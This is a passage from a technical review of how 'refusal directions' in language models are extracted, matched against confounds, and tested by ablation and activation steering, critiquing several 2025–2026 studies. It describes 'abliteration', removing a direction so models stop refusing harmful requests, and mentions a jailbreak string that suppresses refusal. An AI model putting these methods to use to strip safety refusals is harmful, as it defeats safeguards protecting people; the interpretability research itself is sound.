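A smaller comparison suggests that the damage from padding depends on the layer. *Refusal as a Single Direction in Qwen-1.8B-Chat* compares directions from padded batches with directions from prompts run one at a time. The cosine between the two directions was 0.98 at layer 1, fell to 0.69 at layer 8 and was about 0.99 from layer 15 until just before the last layer. An average over all layers would partly hide the drop.

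Unmasked padding can also create a confound when the two prompt sets differ in length. If the longest prompt in a batch has 40 tokens, a 12-token prompt gets 28 padding tokens and a 35-token prompt gets five. The set with shorter prompts would then have more padding on average, and the difference-in-means vector would include the effect of that extra padding. Himelstein and colleagues didn't measure this because they gave every prompt the same amount of padding within each test. Researchers can check for the problem by running a few prompts individually and comparing their activations with those from the batch.

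## Does matching harmful and harmless prompts remove the confounds?

Matching removes a confound only if the harmful and harmless prompts are alike in that respect. A matched pair is two prompts with the same topic, wording and format that differ only in the property under study, such as harmfulness. In the earlier example, matching on topic removed topic from the vector $(2, 3, 1)$ but left length in.

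*CG-Probes* (2026) trains probes to grade patients' questions on subjects from liver metastases to parking, and pairs each question with a higher-grade variant on the same topic. It also keeps all questions on a topic in the same data split, so no probe is tested on a topic it was trained on.

### How unmatched directions score matched prompts

A direction extracted from unmatched prompts can separate harmful from harmless requests very well, but do less well when the requests are on the same topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for five models, two of them altered to refuse less, from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. These directions separated new AdvBench prompts from harmless XSTest prompts almost perfectly (AUC 0.996 to 0.999).

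Schwarz then applied them to 70 matched pairs that a language model wrote and Schwarz reviewed by hand. Each pair contrasted a harmful request with legitimate work on the same topic. The AUCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and they dropped similarly on three further collections with 380 pairs.

The harmful prompt still scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of the 70 pairs, so the directions carry some information about harm. But scores vary so much across topics that no single cutoff works well. Cutoffs meant to catch about 95% of harmful prompts also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless partners. Schwarz took the maximum of each activation coordinate over all tokens, so these numbers apply only roughly to directions extracted from a template token.

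### How researchers build a matched set

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built an unusually well-controlled set to compare two kinds of refusal. In a knowledge refusal, the model declines because it can't know the answer. In a safety refusal, it declines because the request is harmful or invades someone's privacy. Each of their 213 quadruples has one prompt of each kind, plus a control for each, which is a near-copy that the model should answer. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number, and only the target changes:

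| | Refusal prompt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | a character in a novel | the Library of Congress |
| **Safety** | a named neighbour | the apartment building's management office |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 pairs of refusal prompts from shared templates in 20 categories, such as personal data, forged documents and medical advice. It was told not to use giveaway words such as "fictional", "illegally" and "hack". Automated rules then removed pairs that differed too much in length or lacked a clear reason for refusal, which left 475. GPT-5 judged these for quality and kept 384, about a third of which were marked as needing small edits.

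GPT-4o-mini then wrote each control as a minimal edit of its refusal prompt. The control had to keep the refusal prompt's opening and key terms, and the two prompts had to share at least half of their combined distinct words. The control also had to pass automated checks that a model could plausibly answer it. This left 269 quadruples.

Son and colleagues last filtered the quadruples by model behaviour. They tested Llama-3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a version of each that they had fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal, and kept a quadruple only if all six models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. The advantage is that every model's direction comes from the same 213 quadruples.

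In the paper's general safety tests, the unmodified Llama-3 8B refused only 21% of AdvBench prompts, while Zhao and colleagues measured 96%. Yet the same model had to refuse all 213 safety prompts, which avoid openly harmful wording. The 21% figure raises doubts about how the paper counted refusals, and the two tests may have counted them differently.

### What the alignment of the two directions shows

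For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted each control's activation from that of its matched refusal prompt and averaged the differences. This gives the ordinary difference-in-means vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. At the layer where the knowledge and safety directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models. A separate matched set of 125 examples based on XSTest gave a similarity of 0.76 in Qwen3.5 9B.

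The prompts in a quadruple share a template, so the researchers checked whether the template could explain why the two kinds of refusal prompt have similar activations. If it could, they reasoned, the two controls should be at least as similar to each other as the two refusal prompts. The controls were more similar in every model and at every layer. In Llama 3, for example, the cosine similarity was 0.938 for the controls and 0.898 for the refusal prompts.

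Son and colleagues conclude that the template doesn't explain the similarity, even though the template explanation predicts that the controls would be more similar. Their check makes it unlikely that the refusal prompts are unusually alike, for instance because GPT-4o-mini gave them shared wording that the controls lack, but it doesn't show that the similarity comes from refusal.

Subtracting the controls protects better against template effects. It cancels whatever a prompt shares with its control, so a template common to all four prompts can't align the two directions by itself. But it doesn't cancel differences between refusal prompts and controls, and a difference that is the same for both kinds of refusal will push both directions the same way.

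The phone number example contains two such differences. Both refusal prompts name a person, while both controls name an institution or office. The refusal prompts are also longer than their controls, with 18 words against 12 in the knowledge pair and 16 against 13 in the safety pair. GPT-4o-mini's instructions for writing controls included this example and recommended public institutions as targets for both kinds of control. Part of the 0.70 to 0.79 could therefore reflect the difference between people and institutions. Adding quadruples in which all four prompts name people would test this.

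Two of the paper's other analyses add less than they seem to. Son and colleagues split each direction into a part shared by both kinds of refusal and a remainder, and found lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 for the shared part and 0.32 to 0.39 for the remainder. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, these lengths are always

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

so they restate the cosine. The researchers also ran a permutation test that randomly swaps the knowledge and safety labels within each quadruple. Swapping mixes the two kinds in both averages, which makes the resulting directions more alike. The test therefore shows whether the two kinds are interchangeable, not whether they are more aligned than chance. Randomly swapping refusal prompts with their controls, separately for each kind, would give a suitable null distribution.

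Probe results show that the safety and knowledge prompts are not interchangeable. A probe trained on the safety prompts and their controls classified 81% to 86% of the knowledge prompts and controls correctly. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts and their controls classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts and controls correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even on new safety prompts, the safety probes scored only 82% to 86%, although the models refused every safety prompt and answered every control. These probes read a layer between a quarter and halfway through the network, where the decision whether to refuse may be incomplete. The 213 pairs may also be too few to find the boundary.

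### A matched contrast with almost no effect

Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, reports a result that seems to be evidence against matching altogether. (Abliteration is a nickname for removing refusals by removing a direction.) Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories and wrote matching harmless prompts for each category by hand. The harmless prompts for hacking, for example, covered network administration and defensive security. Petrov compared these matched prompts with an unmatched set of 400 general harmless prompts.

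On Qwen3.5 2B, removing directions extracted from the unmatched contrast stopped every refusal on ten harmful test prompts, while removing those extracted from the matched contrast left at least nine of the ten refusals in place.

Ten prompts are enough to show a difference this large, but the result comes from one small model with an unusual architecture. The two contrasts also differed in more than topic. The unmatched one used the same 400 harmless prompts for every category, while the matched one used a separate set for each, and Petrov doesn't give the size of those sets. The unmatched set also wasn't free of sensitive topics. A classifier found 859 matches between the 400 prompts and the harmful categories, although an average of more than two per prompt suggests that it counted too many matches.

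Petrov's explanation is that matching cancels most of the difference between the two averages. The matched difference was about a tenth as long as the unmatched one, and Petrov thinks removing such a short difference would not noticeably affect the model.

That doesn't follow if Petrov first rescaled the vector to length one, as in standard directional ablation. Vectors of length 0.1 and 10 that point the same way then become identical, so removing either has the same effect. If Petrov instead used the raw vector $r$, the subtracted part is $r r^{\top}x$, which grows with the square of the vector's length. A vector one-tenth as long then removes only a hundredth as much. The matched contrast would seem to fail, but only because the vector wasn't rescaled.

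Petrov doesn't say whether the vectors were rescaled. But a second matched version used singular value decomposition, which normally returns vectors of length one, and it didn't prevent a single refusal. Vector length can't explain that failure unless something later changed the lengths.

In activation addition, a shorter vector moves the activation less, but researchers can compensate by increasing the strength. When Son and colleagues rescaled their matched directions and added them to the control prompts, refusals generally increased. The effect was large in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. So a matched direction can influence refusal, at least when added.

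### Noise as a rival explanation

A short difference is also harder to estimate. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the averages, meaning the one that unlimited prompts of the same kind would give. Let $V$ be the noise variance per prompt, summed over all the numbers in an activation. With $n$ independent prompts in each set, the noise in the estimated difference has an average squared length of $2V/n$. If this noise is spread over many directions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true differences is roughly

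$$\cos \approx \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{\|\delta\|^2 + 2V/n}}$$

Suppose the true difference has length 1 and the total noise variance is 100. With 50 prompts per set, the squared noise length is $200/50 = 4$, and the cosine between the estimated and true differences is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. With 500 prompts per set, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1.4}$, or about 0.85. An unmatched difference of length 10 with the same noise would reach 0.98 with only 50 prompts per set.

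Rescaling the vector doesn't help here, because its direction is wrong. Ablating an estimated direction removes a share of the component along the true direction equal to the square of the cosine between the two. That share is 20% with 50 prompts and 71% with 500, so ablating the direction estimated from 50 prompts might well leave most refusals intact.

A noise variance of 100 is plausible. In Gemma-2 9B, Joad and colleagues compared directions computed from 32 refused harmful and 32 answered harmless prompts with a direction computed from many thousands of prompts, and found an average cosine of 0.96. By the formula above, the noise variance was about 1.4 times the squared length of the difference. If matching made the difference a tenth as long and left the noise unchanged, the ratio would be about 136. Petrov had about 53 harmful prompts per category. At that ratio, with as many harmless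 prompts, the expected cosine would be 0.40.

This estimate uses a noise level from a different model, and prompts within one category probably vary less than a mixed collection. A stronger objection is that Petrov removed the directions from all nine categories together. If each has a cosine of 0.45 with a shared refusal direction and their noise is independent, their average has a cosine of about 0.83, so removing all nine should have taken out at least 69% of the refusal component.

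Petrov's own measurements also suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the failure of the matched directions. Petrov measured how well the extracted directions captured the difference in activations between similar prompts, using 18 pairs in which the model refused one prompt and answered the other. The average score was 60.2% for the matched directions and 68.9% for the unmatched ones. The gap should have been much larger if the matched directions were mostly noise. Noise may still have contributed, and a problem in the implementation remains possible.

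A split-half test would estimate how much noise there was. The researcher randomly divides the prompts into two halves, extracts a direction from each and computes the cosine $c$ between them. The Spearman–Brown formula, $2c/(1+c)$, converts this cosine into a reliability for the full set. The square root of the reliability estimates the cosine between the full-set direction and the true difference. In the example with 50 prompts per set, the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.11. That gives a reliability of 0.2, and taking the square root recovers the example's cosine of 0.45.

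Reblitz-Richardson ran this test on a refusal direction extracted from OLMo-3 7B with 400 prompts per set and found a reliability of 0.99. Noise is therefore not a serious problem for that direction, but the test can't detect confounds, because they are the same in both halves.

Narrower contrasts seem to give noisier estimates of the refusal direction. In Joad and colleagues' data, repeated estimates of the usual direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones, had an average cosine similarity of 0.92. When both sets were harmless and the model refused only one of them, the average was 0.77.

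Pairing individual prompts can cancel some of the noise. If the two prompts in a pair share a fraction $\rho$ of their noise, for instance because both concern the same bank or the same chemical, that part cancels and the squared noise length falls to $2V(1-\rho)/n$. With $\rho = 0.8$, the cosine for 50 pairs rises from 0.45 to about 0.75. Petrov matched whole categories instead of individual prompts, so this reduction doesn't apply there.

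Even very close pairs leave some noise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* used pairs with identical questions that differed only in the answer at the end, and these still took about 100 examples to pass a cosine of 0.9. Behaviours whose pairs gave less consistent differences needed more examples, and steering worked less reliably for them.

### What matching costs

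Careful matching leaves fewer prompts. Son and colleagues started with 600 candidate pairs and ended with 213 quadruples. At the noise level in the example above, 213 independent prompts per set would give an expected cosine of only 0.72, although close pairing should raise the cosine.

Matching also produces more borderline cases, because a harmless prompt that closely resembles a harmful one is harder to label. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has 115 sets of prompts that keep the task, specificity and complexity fixed and vary only the user's intent, which is benign, malicious or dual-use (open to either reading). The model that wrote the prompts often made the dual-use ones too malicious or too benign. *OpenSafeIntent* used a second model to check the intent of every prompt and dropped sets that still failed after revision.

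Keeping doubtful prompts weakens the contrast. If a share $m$ of each set belongs in the other one, the expected difference shrinks from $\delta$ to $(1-2m)\,\delta$. With 10% of the labels wrong, the difference keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its length, so noise affects the estimate more. Dropping doubtful prompts avoids this, but the direction then describes only clear cases. The rule that six models must all behave as intended has the same effect, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that their set may underrepresent ambiguous and borderline requests.

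Matching can also remove something that contributes to the model's refusals. Suppose a model adds 2 points for a dangerous topic and 2 for a harmful action, and refuses at 3 or more. Pairs matched on topic differ only in the action, so the topic's contribution can't appear in the direction, even though the model wouldn't refuse without it. The matched direction shows what makes the model refuse one request and answer another on the same dangerous topic. To find out what makes it refuse a dangerous request and answer an everyday one, researchers would have to vary topic and action separately.

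Models sometimes refuse harmless questions because of words such as "kill", so alarming words probably contribute to some ordinary refusals too. Son and colleagues ban words such as "hack", which makes their prompts easier to compare, but we may learn little from their safety direction about refusals that depend on such words.

Matched prompts can still differ in wording. Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on AdvBench and Alpaca, and they did barely better than chance on the 70 matched pairs, with AUCs of 0.535 and 0.567. Classifiers trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest reached AUCs of about 0.955. The pairs had lost the vocabulary that separates AdvBench from Alpaca, but other words still distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. An automated judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, found the same topic in 93% of all 450 pairs but the same form of request in only 72%.

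Matched prompts must still differ in some words, because identical prompts can't have different labels. The aim is to keep those words from correlating with harm across the whole set. The accuracy of a text-only classifier trained on some pairs and tested on others measures how far a dataset falls short of this.

Matched training data may not always be necessary. Schwarz also computed difference-in-means directions for three models from 3,008 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, and adjusted them for how much activations vary along each axis. These directions were computed without any matched pairs, but they ranked the harmful prompt higher in all 70 pairs, with AUCs of 0.945 to 0.974. The data, the adjustment, the chat template and the way of combining tokens all changed at once, so it isn't clear which helped. Cutoffs from the same broad data still flagged 13% to 26% of the harmless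 partners as harmful.

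## Does controlling refusal prove that a direction is the model's refusal signal?

A probe's accuracy shows that activations contain information about a label, but the model may never use that information. Ablation and activation addition are stronger tests because they show whether changing the activations changes the model's behaviour. If removing a direction stops refusals and adding it causes them, something along that direction affects whether the model refuses.

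Arditi and colleagues call their direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it had little effect on other abilities, so general damage to the model doesn't explain why the refusals stopped. After the removal, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Its score on TruthfulQA fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, but that benchmark covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss.

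The direction also tracked the model's behaviour when the request stayed the same. In Qwen 1.8B, appending a string that stops the model from refusing harmful requests lowered the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction to about the level for harmless prompts. Random strings of the same length left the similarity high. If the direction represented only the request's topic, the similarity should have stayed high with the first string too, unless that string also hid the topic. That is possible, because the attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the string. The result also comes from only one string and one model.

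The direction's success in the two causal tests is partly expected, because the researchers chose it for how well it stopped and caused refusals on validation prompts. Testing on new prompts helps rule out a direction that worked on the validation prompts by chance, but not a confound that both sets of prompts share.

### Removing a confounded direction

In the earlier example with axes for refusal, topic and length, ablating the difference-in-means vector $(2, 3, 1)$ moves a typical harmful prompt to the position of the harmless ones, so the ablation appears to completely remove refusal. But a short harmful request on an everyday topic, at $(2, 0, 0)$, keeps about 71% of its refusal component. Ablation removes only a fraction of that component equal to the squared cosine between the vector and the refusal axis, which is $4/14$ here. The average harmful training prompt loses its entire refusal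 component however small that cosine is, because it differs from the harmless average by exactly the extracted vector.

The next table shows how much of the original refusal component of 2 remains after ablating this vector or the topic-matched vector $(2, 0, 1)$:

| Harmful prompt | After ablating $(2, 3, 1)$ | After ablating $(2, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Usual topic, usual length $(2, 3, 1)$ | 0 | 0 |
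| Usual topic, short $(2, 3, 0)$ | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Everyday topic, usual length $(2, 0, 1)$ | 1.29 | 0 |
| Everyday topic, short $(2, 0, 0)$ | 1.43 | 0.40 |

Suppose the model refuses whenever the component is above 1. Both vectors then stop every refusal on the usual topics, although their cosines with the refusal axis are 0.53 and 0.89. Their effects differ only on harmful requests about everyday topics. JailbreakBench consists of openly harmful requests much like the training prompts, so a fall in refusals from 95% to 1% on that benchmark could come from either vector.

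The 71% doesn't predict how often a real model would refuse, because real ablation acts at every layer, and later layers may amplify or shrink what is left.

A direction can also control refusal because it represents an input to the decision. If a model treats a topic as a reason to refuse, removing that topic's direction will reduce refusals even if the direction has no refusal component. The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues added to Llama 3 may work this way.

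### Adding a confounded direction

Activation addition has a similar limitation. Adding $(2, 3, 1)$ to a harmless prompt's activation raises its refusal component by 2, just as adding the pure refusal vector $(2, 0, 0)$ would. If the model's decision depends only on that component, we can't distinguish the two vectors by their refusal rates.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the model's output scores by approximately

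$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how each output score responds to each number in the activation. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and $J(v + v_0) = Jv$. Any multiple of $v_0$ can be added to $v$ without changing the result, so infinitely many vectors steer the model equally well. In the example, $v_0$ is $(0, 3, 1)$.

The argument is only approximate because steering vectors are often large. $J$ also differs between prompts, so $v_0$ would have to be inert for every prompt.

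Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and politeness, but not on refusal. Adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector barely changed how strongly classifiers detected the trait, even though perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector shifted the model's output scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. A refusal rate is even coarser than the classifiers' scores because it reduces each reply to one of two values.

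Steering may also act on particular words instead of the decision behind them. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports an example from tasks unrelated to refusal. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect didn't reverse with them, and part of it remained tied to the literal label. A refusal vector could similarly promote phrases such as "I cannot" without changing the model's assessment of the request. Arditi and colleagues exclude directions from the last fifth of the layers, which rules out only the crudest version of this.

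### Eleven kinds of refusal

The two causal tests can give opposite verdicts on the same direction. Joad and colleagues applied both tests to their 11 refusal directions, each extracted from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They steered each model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. For ablation, they used harmful prompts that the model normally refuses. Some of the results for Gemma-2 9B were:

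| Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused after addition | Harmless prompts refused after addition | Refusals stopped by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 100% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 0.0% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | 3.1% |

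Every direction caused refusals when added, but most stopped only a minority of refusals when removed. Removal usually worked somewhat better in Llama-3 8B, where single directions stopped 14% to 39% of refusals. In Qwen 7B, eight of the 11 directions each stopped less than 13%, but the one from XSTest stopped more than 70%.

Joad and colleagues describe steering as a single control knob, but the directions act most alike at high strengths, where the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength of 30, all 11 directions made Gemma refuse 91% to 99% of harmful prompts, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. The directions may still follow much the same curve, with some needing more strength to reach the same point, since the weaker ones caught up as their strength increased.

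The wording of the refusals also differed between directions. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma on harmful prompts that it would have refused anyway. When they used the direction extracted from requests that treat the model as human, every refusal cited the model's nature or lack of ability. When they used the direction extracted from incomplete requests, 76% of replies treated the prompt as unclear. The differences were smaller in Llama.

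Cosines between the directions in Gemma ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Sampling noise can't explain this spread, because repeated samples from the same category gave directions with average cosines above 0.95. But the cosines are hard to interpret, since ten of the 11 directions subtract the same pool of harmless prompts. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompt and $n$ the average for the harmless prompts. If these three points form an equilateral triangle, the cosine between $m_1 - n$ and $m_2 - n$ is 0.5. The typical range in this study, 0.4 to 0.6, is centered on this value, which can arise without a shared refusal feature.

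The source of the prompts may also matter. Two safety directions were each computed from two prompt sets within a single dataset, WildGuardMix for one and XSTest for the other. Their cosine similarities with the four directions for non-safety refusals were between −0.06 and 0.31. The other five safety directions were computed from prompt sets in different datasets, and their cosine similarities with the same four were between 0.33 and 0.72. Differences between datasets could produce this pattern if the vectors captured them, although the categories also differ in content.

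Joad and colleagues checked whether their directions tracked the topic of the prompts rather than the reason for refusing. They used a language model to sort the prompts into 18 subjects and found that every category of refusal covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then extracted new directions. In one of the six rewritings, the number of replies that gave the intended reason rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. In the other five, it changed by between −3 and +7. They conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only one of the six rewritings shows this clearly.

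They also infer that the different kinds of refusal share a common component, because ablating a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 kinds worked much better. According to the main results, ablating this direction stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. But in the paper's detailed results, the plain mixture averaged only 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen over five runs. The main figures for Gemma and Llama match the best of five runs with a mixture restricted to short questions that the model clearly refused. The main figure for Qwen matches the result for a direction extracted from WildGuardMix alone.

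In Gemma, even the plain mixture clearly beat every single-category direction, but in Llama and Qwen some single-category directions beat the plain mixture. There is therefore evidence for a shared component, but it is weaker than the main results suggest.

Small changes in how prompts were selected also had a large effect. The general safety direction in the table came from 64 WildGuardMix prompts, selected by how the model responded. Another direction came from 64 prompts in the same dataset, selected by the dataset's refusal labels. In Gemma, ablating the first direction stopped 1.8% of refusals, and ablating the second direction stopped 75.8%.

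Another test resembles the $(2, 0, 0)$ example. Ablating a safety-derived direction in Gemma left refusal rates of 0% to 15% on the safety categories, but 34% to 45% on the four non-safety categories. A direction confounded with topic would produce this pattern, because the non-safety prompts lack the safety prompts' topics, but so would partly separate mechanisms for the two kinds of refusal.

### Searching for more directions

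Difference-in-means gives one direction per contrast, so it can't show how many others would also control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) uses optimisation to search for directions instead. The search starts from a random vector and adjusts it until removing it stops refusals, adding it causes them, and removing it on harmless prompts changes little.

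They then looked for families of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions can affect each other. Removing one leaves an activation's projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers compute new updates from the altered activation. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

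Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion. Most were less effective than the difference-in-means direction, but removing several at once stopped more refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar improvement.

This is good evidence that the optimised directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the model uses them as separate refusal signals, because the search was designed to find vectors that pass the causal tests. The directions were also trained to produce the same target replies, which the model generated while the researchers ablated or added its difference-in-means direction. They may therefore be different ways of producing the same replies, and Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that the shared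 targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) asked how many directions are needed to control refusal. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from 200 contrastive examples and tested them on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. For ordinary safety refusals, one direction worked about as well as several. Three extraction methods gave effective directions in Qwen and two in Llama.

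The methods may be less different than they sound. K-means with a single cluster is the same as difference-in-means. Singular value decomposition gives nearly the same direction if the average difference is large compared with the variation among examples. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, so it is the best test of whether a distinct direction works, and it succeeded in Qwen but failed in Llama.

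The same study tested refusals that have nothing to do with safety, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the model was instructed to refuse everything. Ablating even five directions had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent. Wang, Miehling and colleagues conclude that this kind of refusal has a richer geometry. But they extracted these directions differently, by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same question at the end of the reply. By that point, whether the model refuses is already settled. The result shows that these five directions don't control general refusal, but another set of five might.

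### One mechanism or several?

Many different directions could work because they all feed one mechanism. Suppose that the model has a single refusal signal along a unit vector $u$, and that each extracted direction is

$$d_i = 0.6\,u + 0.8\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is a unit vector for something specific to one category, perpendicular to $u$ and to all the others. Any two of these directions have a cosine of only 0.36. Adding any of them strengthens the refusal signal, but ablating one removes only 36% of a component along $u$, so many refusals may survive. The category-specific parts partly cancel in an average. With 11 categories, the average direction has a cosine of 0.93 with $u$, and ablating it removes 86%.

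Alternatively, the model could have 11 separate mechanisms along perpendicular directions, any of which can trigger a refusal. Adding any one direction would still cause refusals, and removing one would leave the other ten intact. The steering results would be the same as before, but ablating the average direction would remove only one eleventh (about 9%) of each component.

Ablating a mixed direction can therefore help distinguish the two accounts, and Joad and colleagues' results fall somewhere between them. In Gemma, ablating the plain mixture stopped an average of 57% of safety refusals and 16% of the others. This is consistent with safety refusals sharing a mechanism and the other refusals depending on something additional. In Llama, the averages were 30% of safety refusals and 52% of the others. The share of a component that ablation removes is also only loosely related to the share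 of refusals that ablation stops.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from tracing what happens after steering. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compared three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, one computed by difference-in-means and two trained to change the model's replies. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

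For each vector, the researchers identified a circuit, meaning the connections between parts of the model that carry the steering effect. About a tenth of the connections reproduced 85% of the effect. The circuits for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90%, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect.

So vectors that point in quite different directions can act through nearly the same connections. But Cheng and colleagues applied all three vectors at the same layer and designed them to control refusals of harmful requests. Vectors for other kinds of refusal might use different circuits. The circuits also show how the model refuses when steered, which may differ from how it refuses on its own.

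Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, argue that separate mechanisms control different kinds of refusal. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says, both of which Gemma-2 9B refuses. Classifiers trained to separate each kind from neutral questions gave two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.252. They then removed 250 sparse autoencoder features associated with each direction, one set at a time. Removing the harm features lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-related questions at 100%. Removing the self-reference features lowered refusals of self-related questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%.

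The second effect may be mostly a change in wording. Removing the self-reference features raised compliance, as rated by a language model, by only 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the confidence interval included zero. Many formal refusals had turned into evasive answers.

Khindkar and Povarova also tried to distinguish two complete refusal circuits from two detectors that feed a shared refusal stage by repeating the ablation at three layers. Removing the harm features barely changed compliance with harmful requests at layer 9, but raised it by 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Removing the self-reference features had a small effect on self-related questions at all three layers. The researchers take this difference as evidence for two circuits.

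But at layer 31, removing the harm features also raised compliance on self-related questions by 0.65, as we would expect if the two kinds of refusal shared a late stage. Khindkar and Povarova suggest instead that this layer produces the language of refusal, but the two kinds would then still share that step. The experiment used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category, too few to settle the question.

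## Which controls make an ablation or steering test informative?

Ablating a direction or steering with it can change how often a model refuses without showing what the direction represents. Even the narrower claim that this particular direction affects refusal needs controls, because any large enough disturbance might stop a model from refusing, and gibberish counts as an answer if responses are checked only for apologies.

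### Random directions

The simplest control repeats the test with a random direction. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, ablated one, three and five random directions in Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the 8B and 14B models, the refusal rate stayed exactly the same even when ten were ablated. In the 1.7B model, compliance with harmful requests rose from 22% to 45%. A reply counted as compliance only if it provided harmful information, so gibberish probably doesn't explain the increase.

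If a refusal direction raised compliance in that small model from 22% to 70%, general disturbance could account for up to 23 of the 48 points. The unchanged rates in the larger models are reassuring but not conclusive, because those models refused almost everything to begin with. A random direction could have weakened their refusals without producing any compliance. The log-odds of refusal would show shifts too small to change the response.

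Ablating a random direction also changes an activation very little. In 4,096 dimensions, the removed component is typically only 1.6% as long as the activation, as the earlier figures for chance cosines imply. If the projection onto the refusal direction is 20% of the activation's length, ablating that direction makes a change about 13 times as large, so the two ablations differ in size as well as direction.

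Activation addition allows a fairer comparison, because researchers can give the extracted vector and the random control the same length. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, extracted three directions in Qwen3 4B, one each for harmful requests, ambiguous questions and questions about fictional things. Adding or subtracting them changed how often the model declined to answer, while random vectors of the same length had no systematic effect. The random control used a single run, whereas the main results average three, but it's still good evidence that the effect wasn't due to the length of the added vectors.

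The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies tasks other than refusal, compares each ablation with 500 random ones and computes

$$p = \frac{m+1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the number of random directions and $m$ is how many of them have at least as large an effect. The smallest possible value with 500 is about 0.002. With five it is 1/6, or 0.17, so a direction that beats all five still falls well short of the usual 0.05 threshold. Reaching that takes at least 19.

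### Directions from an irrelevant contrast

A random vector is nearly perpendicular to everything the model represents, so adding or removing it may barely affect later layers. The average difference in activations between two sets of real prompts lies along directions in which activations vary, and it can reflect differences in topic, wording and style that later layers use. A harder control is therefore a direction extracted in the same way from prompts that differ in an irrelevant property, such as harmless questions about cooking and harmless questions about sport. It should match the refusal direction in number of prompts, layer, token position and vector length. If it changes refusals just as much, the refusal direction's success has little to do with refusal.

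*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports a case where the choice of control changes the conclusion. When Qwen had to put verbs into the past tense, the task's steering vector produced 54% of the effect of copying in activations from successful prompts at all the remaining layers. Random vectors of the same length produced about 18%, while other structured vectors of that length produced 61% to 67%. Using only random vectors as a control would have wrongly suggested that the effect was specific to the task's vector. In Llama, where the task was translation into Spanish, the effect was specific to the task's own vector.

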